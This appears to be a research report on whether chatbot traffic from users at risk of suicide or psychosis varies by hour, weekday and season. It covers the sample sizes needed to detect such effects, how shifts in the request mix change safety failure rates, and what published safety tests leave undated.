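| Change | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More personal use at weekends | From about 35 to just under 50 percent of Claude conversations | Strong: repeats weekly, and Copilot had a similar work and leisure pattern in 2025 |
| Different topics at different hours | Recipe requests at 2.3 times their average at 6 p.m. | Strong for common topics, but shares can rise at night while numbers fall |
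| Less schoolwork in school holidays | From over 460 million to over 180 million US messages a week on ChatGPT | Strong for the direction: data from three companies agree. The size rests on one school year |
| Tax questions before the US deadline | Eight times the May average | One year, but the sudden drop after the deadline leaves few other explanations |
| Relationship conversations on Valentine's Day | Unknown, ranks only | Limited: one day, one company |
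| Total ChatGPT use halving in summer | Unknown | Weak: OpenRouter's figures don't measure ChatGPT |
| Changes at Christmas and New Year | Unknown | No daily figures: the Copilot sample ends in September, and "Cadences" covers spring |

Suicide rates in many countries differ most from the average on the missing days. A company that keeps daily records could look for a change in its traffic by comparing 25 December in countries where it is a public holiday with the same date in countries where it is a working day. This is harder for New Year's Day, because so many countries have the day off, but the company could also use the Lunar New Year, which falls on a different date each year and is a holiday in only some countries. It could make both comparisons now if it has kept last winter's records.

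## Counting users at risk, and how large a sample a calendar effect needs

Nobody appears to have published evidence that users at risk write to general-purpose chatbots more on some weekdays or in some seasons than in others. The evidence is better that people express low mood to chatbots in the evening and at night, but low mood is much more common than suicidal planning or psychosis. Users at risk are so rare that detecting a 15 percent difference between two kinds of day requires data on about a million people, which few organizations besides AI companies have.

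### What developers publish

The most detailed estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
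| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI gives a single figure for each share, with no breakdown by hour or date, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve and its users' behavior changes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no newer shares. It describes short notes that carry safety-related context from one conversation to a later one, which can reveal warning signs that are clear only in combination. If OpenAI used such notes in a future count, it might find more users at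 risk even if its users had not changed.

Figures from other developers aren't directly comparable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is a share of conversations, not users, and vulnerability is a broader category than suicidal thinking. Anthropic also runs a classifier on claude.ai that displays crisis resources when a conversation suggests suicidal thoughts, but its account of the system doesn't include how often this happens. On Ash, the share flagged for possible suicide or self-injury was about 4 percent, which is unsurprising for a mental-health chatbot. Developers of companion apps don't appear to publish comparable shares, though emotional reliance is probably more common on those apps than on ChatGPT.

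### Evidence on hours, weekdays and seasons

The closest evidence on timing comes from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, in which 766 people in the US, UK and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories and answered a depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2 percent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 percent for the others. If everyone had the same number of conversations, the 195 would account for 33 percent of conversations during those hours and 25 percent during the rest of the day.

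The difference was the same when the researchers used only the 90 days before the questionnaire, so old conversations don't explain it, but insomnia, shift work or caring for someone at night might. A high depression score doesn't make someone a user at risk by this field's usual definition, since most people with moderate symptoms aren't suicidal.

Microsoft's data show a similar rise at night. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, emotional wellbeing made up 3.4 percent of health questions in the morning and daytime, 4.3 percent in the evening and 5.2 percent at night. The share could rise from 3.4 to 5.2 percent with no more questions about emotional wellbeing if all other health questions fell by 36 percent, and research and medical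 paperwork do become less common at night. The category also includes requests for stress-management routines and questions about how to support a friend, so it's a loose measure of risk.

Chin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, studied SimSimi, a chatbot that people use for small talk and entertainment. Messages with words such as "sad" or "depress" peaked between 7 and 8 p.m. in Canada, the UK and the US, and between 9 and 10 p.m. in Malaysia and the Philippines. In the two Asian countries, general conversation was more common between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., so the evening peak there didn't just reflect overall use.

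Other services have different patterns. *A Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot* (Booth, Potts and colleagues, 2023) examined logs from 579 adults who used ChatPal, a mostly scripted wellbeing chatbot. Use peaked at breakfast, at lunchtime and around 5 p.m., with no peak at night. On a crisis text service with human counselors, suicidal thoughts came up in 28 percent of morning conversations and 22 percent of afternoon ones, according to *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020). ChatPal's logs measure use rather than distress, but the crisis service's figures are a reason not to assume that the most serious conversations always come late in the day.

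An app's reminders can also affect when people use it. In *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)*, activity rose around 8 p.m., when participants received a daily reminder. Some of them checked in only to report that nothing was wrong.

There is much less evidence on differences between days of the week. Anthropic (2026) found a weekend shift toward emotional support, but many of those conversations show no sign of danger. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* reports that students used a mental-health chatbot most on Fridays and Saturdays, but the sample was so small that only one student used it between 4 and 9 p.m. Neither result resembles the Monday peak in suicide deaths, though neither measures suicidal thinking.

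The closest to direct evidence on seasons still comes from the digital peer-support service, where the peak month for disclosures of active suicidal thoughts depended on the measure. The SimSimi data run from May 2016 to December 2020, long enough to look for a seasonal pattern, but Chin and colleagues analyzed timing only by hour. The study of donated ChatGPT histories found that people with more depressive symptoms had more months with a high share of mental-health conversations, but it did not analyze when in the year those months fell.

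### Why the count is difficult

When few users are at risk, even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.15 percent of users are at risk, and a classifier detects 80 percent of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 0.22 percent of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. If the share of users at risk rose by 15 percent, the flagged share would rise by only 8 percent, because the number of false alarms would barely change. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it doesn't publish its error rates.

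False alarms may also vary with the calendar. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide as well as personal disclosures. If a classifier flagged essays on *Romeo and Juliet*, its count would rise in term time and fall in the holidays, much as teenagers' suicide risk does. An evaluator could check for this by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations from each period.

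Time zones can put conversations on the wrong day. If a company records dates in Coordinated Universal Time, a message sent from California at 6 p.m. on Sunday counts as Monday, so a comparison of Sundays with Mondays would mix the two. Chin and colleagues matched each message to the standard time zone of the user's country, but Canada and the US each have several. If they used Eastern Time for the whole US, a message sent from Los Angeles at 5 p.m. would count toward the 8 p.m. total.

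People may also tell a new model more than they told the old one. In the donated chat histories studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, conversations about mental health were 19 percent more common with GPT-4o than with an early GPT-3.5 model, which is more than the 15 percent difference an evaluator might be looking for. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful patterns, such as users handing value-laden decisions to Claude, became more common in conversations that users had left feedback on, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the new models, a change in who left feedback, or something else.

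### The sample size for a 15 percent difference

A 15 percent difference is a reasonable target because it is close to the largest Monday effect in suicide deaths and to the US difference between August and December. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of users needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share on ordinary days and *p*₂ is the share on the other kind of day. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if there were no real difference, the test would still report one 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

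If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning on ordinary days, a 15 percent increase brings the share to 0.1725 percent. By the formula, detecting that increase takes about 500,000 users per group. For unsafe replies, suppose the rate is 5 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Detecting a 15 percent increase, to 5.75 per 100,000, takes about 15 million turns per group.

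When *p*₁ is small, detecting a 15 percent difference requires about 750 cases in the ordinary group, however many users or turns it takes to find them. Both answers follow from this simpler rule. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other differences.

| Increase to detect | Cases needed on ordinary days | Users per group at 0.15% | Turns per group at 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
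| 5% | 6,400 | 4.3 million | 130 million |
| 15% | 750 | 500,000 | 15 million |
| 50% | 78 | 52,000 | 1.6 million |
| 100% | 24 | 16,000 | 470,000 |

These sample sizes are low estimates. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is the share of users who show a sign at some point in a week, and the share on any one day may be lower. If it were 0.05 percent, each group would need 1.5 million users. Classifier errors also increase the sample needed. The false alarms in the earlier example would raise it from 500,000 to 1.1 million users per group, because they shrink the measured difference to 8 percent.

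### Repeated messages and too few days

The formula assumes that every observation is independent. Messages aren't, because one person in a crisis may send 50 of them in an evening. If each user contributes *m* messages, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one user's messages are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different users and 1 if they are all the same. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged about 27 turns a week. If *ρ* were 0.05 for unsafe replies, the design effect would be 2.3, and the required sample would rise from 15 million turns to 34.5 million. No published study gives the value of *ρ*, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from the company's data.

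For signs of suicidal thinking, *ρ* is probably much higher. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15 percent of users send all of the 0.05 percent of messages with such signs, and each write as many messages as other users do. A third of their messages would then contain a sign, and no one else's would, which makes *ρ* about 0.33. At 27 messages per user, the design effect is 9.7, so the evaluator needs about 14.5 million messages per group, from about 540,000 users, instead of the 1.5 million that would be enough without clustering. Counting messages instead of users therefore does little to reduce the sample needed.

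A few very active accounts make the problem worse. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users had 1.8 conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 248. When users differ this much, *m* in the formula becomes the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, which is about 34,000. Even a *ρ* of 0.01 would multiply the required sample by more than 300. Chin and colleagues avoided this by randomly choosing one message from each user. An evaluator could also count each user once per day, which keeps more of the data but still requires an adjustment for people who return on several days.

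Observations are also clustered by day, because everyone who writes on the same day shares the same news and the same version of the model. Suppose the share of users at risk typically varies by 10 percent from day to day for reasons unrelated to the calendar. Even with unlimited users, an evaluator would need about seven days of each kind to detect a 15 percent difference. Collecting data from seven Mondays takes seven weeks. Four Christmas Days would be enough if there were plenty of ordinary days for comparison, but collecting that data takes at least three years. Comparing countries with and without a holiday on the same date can shorten the wait.

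### What the lack of evidence means

Outside researchers had little chance of detecting a 15 percent effect with the data they have. OpenAI's estimate implies that about one person a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a group the size of the 766 ChatGPT users who donated their histories. A study that small could miss even a large calendar effect.

Access to company data would help. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups each analyzed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. None of their published results concerns the timing of users at risk. If one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, a sample of that size would contain about 830 of them. If the sample were divided evenly between two kinds of day and each conversation came from a different user, that would be enough to detect a difference of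 about 20 percent. But two months of data couldn't reveal a seasonal pattern.

It is harder to tell why the companies themselves have published nothing on this. Half a million users is less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly total, so OpenAI could probably collect enough data within a few months to compare weekdays. It may not have looked, may have found nothing worth reporting, or may have decided not to publish. The lack of published evidence is therefore no reason to assume that the number of users at risk follows the pattern of suicide deaths, or that it stays even through the year.

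A published null result would be useful if the sample were large enough. With 500,000 independent users in each group and the same share at risk in both, the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.90 to 1.11. This result would rule out a 15 percent increase if the sample covered enough days and the classifier made few false alarms.

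## Calculating whether a change in the mix changes a safety figure

An evaluator who can't yet measure a calendar effect can still calculate how an effect of a given size would change a safety figure. The result depends mainly on what share of the model's failures involve users at risk. If those users account for only a small share, even a large seasonal change in their number barely changes the overall failure rate.

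### The weighted average

The overall failure rate *F* at time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = Σ *s*(*g*, *t*) × *r*(*g*, *t*)

where *s* is the share of traffic that comes from group *g*, *r* is that group's conditional failure rate, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Every reply must belong to exactly one group, so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose 0.2 percent of a chatbot's replies go to users at risk, and 2 percent of those replies are unsafe. Of the replies to everyone else, 0.01 percent are unsafe. These invented numbers show how the formula works. Failures are per 100,000 replies.

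| Scenario | At-risk share | At-risk conditional rate | At-risk failures | All failures | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 0.20% | 2% | 4.0 | 13.98 | |
| At-risk share up 15 percent | 0.23% | 2% | 4.6 | 14.58 | +4% |
| Conditional rate doubles | 0.20% | 4% | 8.0 | 17.98 | +29% |
| Both | 0.23% | 4% | 9.2 | 19.18 | +37% |

The 15 percent rise in the at-risk share raises the total by only 4 percent because at-risk users account for 29 percent of all failures, and 29 percent of 15 is about 4.

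In practice, self-harm failures can be a much smaller share of the total than in the example. In two weeks of ChatGPT traffic in March 2026, Williams and colleagues found 3.7 replies per 100,000 that gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, close to the 4.0 in the example. The rates for their 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 312 per 100,000, counting a reply twice if it fits two categories. Self-harm is 1.2 percent of that sum, so a 15 percent rise in self-harm failures would increase the sum by less than 0.2 percent. A seasonal change of that size would show up in a separate figure for self-harm but not in the combined one.

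Conditional rates are harder to calculate from published numbers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 50 in 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If all 3.7 failures were replies to such messages, the conditional rate would be 7.4 percent. But the same calculation for emotional reliance gives 32.1 failures per 30 messages showing signs of it, which is impossible if only those messages can lead to a failure. The two sets of figures come from different models, dates and definitions, and a model can encourage dependence in someone who shows no sign of it yet. An evaluator therefore has to take shares and failures from the same period and sort them into the same groups.

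*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies one term of the formula to test scores. For each category of harmful prompt, it multiplies the share that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in the WildChat conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 19 percent of test prompts about sexual content and 15 percent of those about violence or extremism. The resulting estimates are about 1,150 and 120 failures per 100,000 requests. They differ much more than the test scores because requests for sexual content are far more common. Test prompts are often harder than real requests, so the method is better for comparing categories than for predicting a rate.

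### Splitting a change into its parts

When a failure rate differs between two periods, an evaluator can divide the difference into three parts:

Δ*F* = Σ Δ*s* × *r* + Σ *s* × Δ*r* + Σ Δ*s* × Δ*r*

*s* and *r* are the values in the first period, and Δ is the change from the first period to the second. The first sum is the effect of the changed shares, the second that of the changed conditional rates, and the third their interaction. In the last row of the table, the total rises by 5.2 per 100,000. Of this, 0.6 comes from the larger at-risk share, 4.0 from the doubled conditional rate, and 0.6 from the interaction, which arises because the additional at-risk users also get the worse replies.

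The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of decomposition in 1955. Her two-part version removes the interaction by using the average of the two periods instead of the first period's values. For the same example, it assigns 0.9 to the shares and 4.3 to the conditional rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that the method needs only the shares and rates, not the individual records, so a company could publish a seasonal decomposition without releasing any conversations.

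The answer depends on the reference period. The larger at-risk share adds 0.6 per 100,000 with the first period's rates, but 1.2 with the second's. Even the direction can change. Suppose a model handles teenagers worse than adults in June but, after an update, better than adults in December. A rise in the share of teenagers then makes the overall figure worse if calculated with June's rates, but better with December's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reversals aren't limited to small samples or contrived numbers. Evaluators should calculate the split both ways and be cautious if the conclusions differ.

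### More traffic at the same rates

If the ordinary period in the example has 10 million replies a day, 1,398 of them are unsafe, and 400 of those go to users at risk. If traffic grows by 20 percent and every share and rate stays the same, users at risk receive 480 unsafe replies a day. That is an increase of 80, compared with 60 from the 15 percent rise in their share.

The failure rate and the number of unsafe replies can also move in opposite directions. If 2 million homework replies a day disappear in July and nothing else changes, the overall failure rate rises by 7 percent, to 14.98 per 100,000, while the daily number of unsafe replies falls from 1,398 to 1,198. Users at risk still receive 400 unsafe replies a day.

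The number of unsafe replies can differ from the number of people harmed. The 400 replies could go to 400 people, or to 100 people who each receive four. Yu and colleagues estimate the cost of copyright violations by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of each step between a query and a financial penalty. A similar calculation for users at risk would need the probability that an unsafe reply leads to harm, which is much harder to measure. If that probability and the number of unsafe replies per person stay constant, 20 percent more traffic means 20 percent more people harmed.

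### When reweighting an old test gives the right answer

If only the shares change, an evaluator doesn't need to run a new test. The evaluator can give each old result an *importance weight*, the new share of that kind of case divided by its old share. When the at-risk share goes from 0.20 to 0.23 percent, results for users at risk get a weight of 1.15 and all others a weight of 0.9997. The weighted average is 14.58 per 100,000, the same as in the table.

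Reweighting has two common justifications. *Covariate shift* means some inputs become more or less common, but the outcome for a given input stays the same. *Label shift* means the share of cases in each underlying state changes, but cases in each state look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the difference with a seasonal disease. A system trained in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, flags 5 percent of patients in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, so this is label shift. Assuming covariate shift would be wrong for a system that relied on coughing, because a cough is much more likely to mean pneumonia during an outbreak.

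The same problem can occur with a chatbot. "I can't do this anymore" probably refers to coursework more often in exam weeks than in August. An evaluator who assumed covariate shift would treat the sentence as a sign of the same risk all year, and would overestimate the number of users at risk during exams. An evaluator who assumed label shift would expect users to write the same way all year, whether or not they are at risk, and only the share at risk to change. That assumption is also wrong if exams change how students who aren't at risk write.

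Lipton and colleagues also show how to estimate the new shares from a classifier that makes mistakes. With two groups, the calculation is

at-risk share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the proportion of at-risk cases that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of other cases that it flags. The method assumes label shift, and it needs examples of every group in the old data and a classifier that flags the two groups at different rates. If a classifier detects 80 percent of at-risk messages, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others and flags 0.284 percent of messages overall, then 0.23 percent of messages are at-risk.

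For a model that doesn't change, the reweighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new failure rate, according to *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021). *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) gives the conditions under covariate shift: outcomes for a given input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input in the new data. For example, reweighting a July sample can't account for a kind of December request that is missing from it.

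An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations in a summer sample are about spending Christmas alone, and such conversations make up 1 percent of traffic on Christmas Day. Reweighting the sample to match Christmas Day gives each of the ten a weight of 100. One unsafe reply among them would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, seven times the total failure rate in the ordinary period. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² for weights *w*, would drop from 100,000 to about 50,500. A weight of 1.15 for users at risk would leave the effective sample size almost unchanged.

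Researchers who train models often soften extreme weights by raising them to a power *λ* between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a smaller *λ* makes the result less variable but corrects less of the difference between the old and new data. With *λ* = 0.5, each Christmas conversation gets a weight of 10, so together they count as about 0.1 percent of traffic in the estimate instead of 1 percent. Collecting real Christmas conversations would be better.

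Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to tell whether reweighting is enough. They train a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones, then compare the model's performance in the two periods on the kinds of examples the classifier can't confidently place in either. If performance on these shared examples has changed, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the evaluator probably needs new data. The evaluator also needs new data if the model does badly on examples that were rare or missing before. If the new period only has more of the familiar hard cases, reweighting can work. An evaluator could apply this method to conversations from July and December.

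### When the people inside a category change

Weighting whole categories can't correct for a change in who makes up a category. Suppose that among users at risk, 1 percent of replies to adults and 5 percent of replies to teenagers are unsafe, and teenagers make up a quarter of the group, so the group's rate is 2 percent. If teenagers make up half of the group in October, its rate rises to 3 percent and the overall rate rises from 13.98 to 15.98 per 100,000, an increase of 14 percent. The at-risk share is still 0.2 percent, so the weights are all 1 and the reweighted test predicts no change.

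Separate groups for adults and teenagers would solve the problem if the company knows its users' ages. The example's swing from a quarter to a half is probably too large. In McEvoy and colleagues' Irish hospital data, if adolescents and adults over 25 contributed equally to the year's self-harm visits, adolescents would make up about 43 percent of July's. With the example's failure rates, the conditional rate would be 2.7 percent in July and 3.0 percent on average over the year.

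Conversation length could have a larger effect. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4 percent of single messages that involved clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 14 percent of longer test conversations about these topics. If longer conversations rose from 20 to 30 percent of all conversations with users at risk, the combined failure rate would rise by about a third, from 3.9 to 5.2 percent. These test scores don't predict real rates, but evaluators should record conversation length as well as topic.

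Even identical messages may carry different risks. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores advice by how likely it is to harm the particular user. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt scores 7 out of 7. The same advice might be reasonable for someone with a good salary. If the people who ask about debt in January are poorer than those who ask in June, identical replies to identical questions could do more harm in January.

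### A safety classifier with a fixed threshold

Many products use a classifier to decide when to display crisis resources or send a conversation for review. If its threshold stays fixed, the share of alarms that are correct still depends on how common at-risk messages are:

correct alarms = *s* × *d* / [*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*]

Here *s* is the at-risk share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The table uses a detection rate of 80 percent and an ordinary false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

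| Situation | At-risk share | Messages flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.20% | 0.26% | 62% |
| At-risk share up 15 percent | 0.23% | 0.28% | 65% |
| At-risk share halved | 0.10% | 0.18% | 44% |
| Halloween, at-risk share unchanged | 0.20% | 0.33% | 48% |

If horror fiction rises from 0.5 to 2 percent of messages and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of it, as in the Halloween row, flags rise by 29 percent although no more users are at risk. Applying Lipton and colleagues' correction with the ordinary false-alarm rate would be even more misleading, because the estimated at-risk share would rise by 47 percent. Label shift doesn't hold here, because users who aren't at risk are writing differently.

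Seasonal false alarms of this kind are plausible. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports that the classifier's false alarms come mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts. In advertising, ExchangeWire's *Haunted by keywords* reports that keyword lists wrongly blocked 41 percent of Halloween articles, including recipes for cakes with "fake blood". A system that used context rated only 12 percent of articles unsafe. The figures come from the company that sells that system, and advertising filters have a different purpose from crisis classifiers. Still, a chatbot classifier that uses context would probably raise fewer false alarms at Halloween than a keyword list.

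Standard tests can understate how many alarms will be false in real use. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial safety classifier, used balanced tests, which contained far more harmful text than real traffic does. The detector for gambling harm raised no false alarms in a test of 236 examples, but with so few examples, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of real messages were harmful, as few as 20 percent of alarms might be correct. If 0.2 percent were harmful, as in the table, the figure could be as low as about 5 percent.

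The length of the counting period matters for the same reason. *Suicide risk assessment* models predictions of suicide after discharge from psychiatric care and estimates about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, but 4,600 or more over a single day. Predicting a death is much harder than recognizing signs of risk in what someone has just written, but a smaller share of a classifier's alarms can still be correct for one day's users than for a week's, because fewer people show signs of risk on any one day.

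### Deciding whether the effect is large enough

An evaluator should choose a threshold before looking at the data. For a developer that publishes an overall failure rate, a change of 10 percent might be enough to justify a separate seasonal forecast. When the at-risk group is small, this formula gives a good approximation:

relative change in *F* ≈ *φ* × [(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − 1]

*φ* is the proportion of all failures that involve users at risk in the ordinary period, *a* is the relative change in their share of traffic, and *b* is the relative change in their conditional failure rate. In the example, *φ* is 0.29, so either the share or the conditional rate alone would have to rise by about 35 percent to change the overall rate by 10 percent. If the developer reports failures for users at risk separately, *φ* is 1 and a 10 percent rise in either is enough.

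If the at-risk share changed by as much as US suicide deaths differ between August and December, a relative risk of 1.16, the overall rate in the example would change by less than 5 percent. If the share rose at weekends to about 1.4 times its weekday level, as personal use of Claude does, the overall rate would rise by 11 percent and just pass the threshold. There is no published evidence that the share rises that much. The evaluator should act if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above the threshold and keep the forecast if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator needs more data.

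A percentage threshold isn't enough for decisions about staffing or harm to users, which also depend on the number of cases. In the example, 15 percent more users at risk would mean 60 more unsafe replies a day, which a developer may consider worth preventing even though the overall rate rises by only 4 percent. On Halloween, a service with 10 million messages a day would have about 7,500 extra flags, all of them false. These matter much more if people review every flag than if a flag only displays a banner with a helpline number.

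Health economists make the same distinction. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a study of US primary care in which a safety plan and phone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8 percent of the patients flagged would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the minimum was 1.7 percent. Those percentages don't transfer to chatbots, but a developer can similarly set a minimum share of correct alarms for each response. The developer can then check whether the classifier still meets that minimum in October.

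## Checking what an existing evaluation holds fixed

To estimate a calendar effect, an evaluator needs failure rates for users at risk. Developers' published safety tests are the obvious place to look. Before using a published rate, the evaluator should check which conditions the developer held constant and whether any of them change with the calendar.

### The audit procedure

The evaluator should look for answers to six questions:

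1. Who wrote the prompts, and how did the developer choose them? Real users, experts and AI models write differently, and developers often keep only the hard cases.
2. When did users write them? The release date of the model doesn't answer this. For invented prompts, the evaluator should ask when the authors wrote them and what evidence they used.
3. Which users do they represent? Age and country matter most, because school terms, public holidays and seasons depend on them.
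4. Does the developer give results by category, or only one pooled score?
5. Does the developer present the result as a stress test or as a forecast of how often failures will happen?
6. What date did the model receive when it answered?

The evaluator should also search the prompts for situations that arise mainly at certain times, such as failing an exam, facing a first Christmas after a death, or finding a clinic closed for a holiday. If the prompts are secret, the developer could publish how many involve each situation.

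A missing date isn't evidence that a test is biased. It only prevents outsiders from checking.

### Tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI used them to compare the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on mental health. On two older self-harm tests, it rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent. The dates identify the model versions, but OpenAI doesn't say when the conversations behind the tests took place, so outsiders can't tell whether they include an exam season or Christmas.

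The safety tests in OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra have the same gap. They include self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and tests for users under 18 in six categories. Teenagers' suicide risk follows the school year, so the under-18 tests are a natural place for prompts about exams or the return to school. But OpenAI sorts these tests by type of harm, not by what is happening in the teenager's life. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so a difference between a spring card and an autumn card could come from changes to the tests.

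Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't give the dates when its policy experts wrote the scenarios for the multi-turn tests. The result for suicide and self-harm in those tests was 60 percent, with a 14-point margin. If that margin is a 95 percent interval and the conversations are independent, the test contained only about 47 conversations. The single-turn tests cover seven languages, but a prompt's language doesn't identify the user's country or season. An English prompt about being alone in December could come from London in winter or Sydney in summer.

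Researchers outside these companies have tested how chatbots respond after a user refuses help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions to seek help, and then changed the subject. The researchers counted how many refusals it took before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help.

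*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated teenagers who differed in how much they disclosed, whether they accepted help and whether they objected to the chatbot's limits. The failure rate across all safety criteria fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent when the chatbots had a prompt written with teenagers in mind. Even with that prompt, they failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time.

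| Test | Source of the user's messages | Dates | Calendar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Difficult cases from real use | Model versions only | No mention |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Difficult cases from real use | No collection dates | No mention |
| Anthropic, September 2026, multi-turn | A Claude model following experts' instructions | No writing dates | No mention |
| *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* | A fixed script | Run in September 2026 | Not a test condition |
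| *SAFE-Teen* | Simulated teenagers | No real users to date | Not a test condition |

The developers' tests may still include such situations. For example, one of Anthropic's imaginary users may well have failed an exam. Outsiders can't check because the cards don't list the prompts.

Of these situations, closed services are the easiest to connect with a known weakness. In the scripted conversations, chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply 99.7 percent of the time, so a test that ended there would have found almost no difference between them. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users in Mexican Spanish and US English, warns that a chatbot can pass a static test and still keep repeating one emergency number to someone who wants another option. A person whose therapist is away until January might ask for another option. Anthropic's experts noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes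 validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. This could matter more on a holiday, when a crisis line may be the only service open.

### What a fixed test can measure

These self-harm results are failure rates for hard cases only, so a change in the request mix alone can't make them wrong. It can make a pooled score wrong, because that score depends on the test's own mix of prompts. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67 percent of all single-turn harmful requests, but to 99.30 percent of those about suicide and self-harm. An evaluator who had only the pooled score would overestimate the failure rate on self-harm prompts almost eightfold. Anthropic publishes both figures, so evaluators can avoid this mistake.

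A relative improvement can be even less useful than a pooled score. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent, but gave no starting rate. If this is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which would leave failures in 40 percent of the conversations, or a rise from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave them in 10 percent.

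A test of hard cases can also leave out a situation or include too few examples of it. Suppose five of 47 test conversations involve a holiday and the model handles all five well. Its true failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

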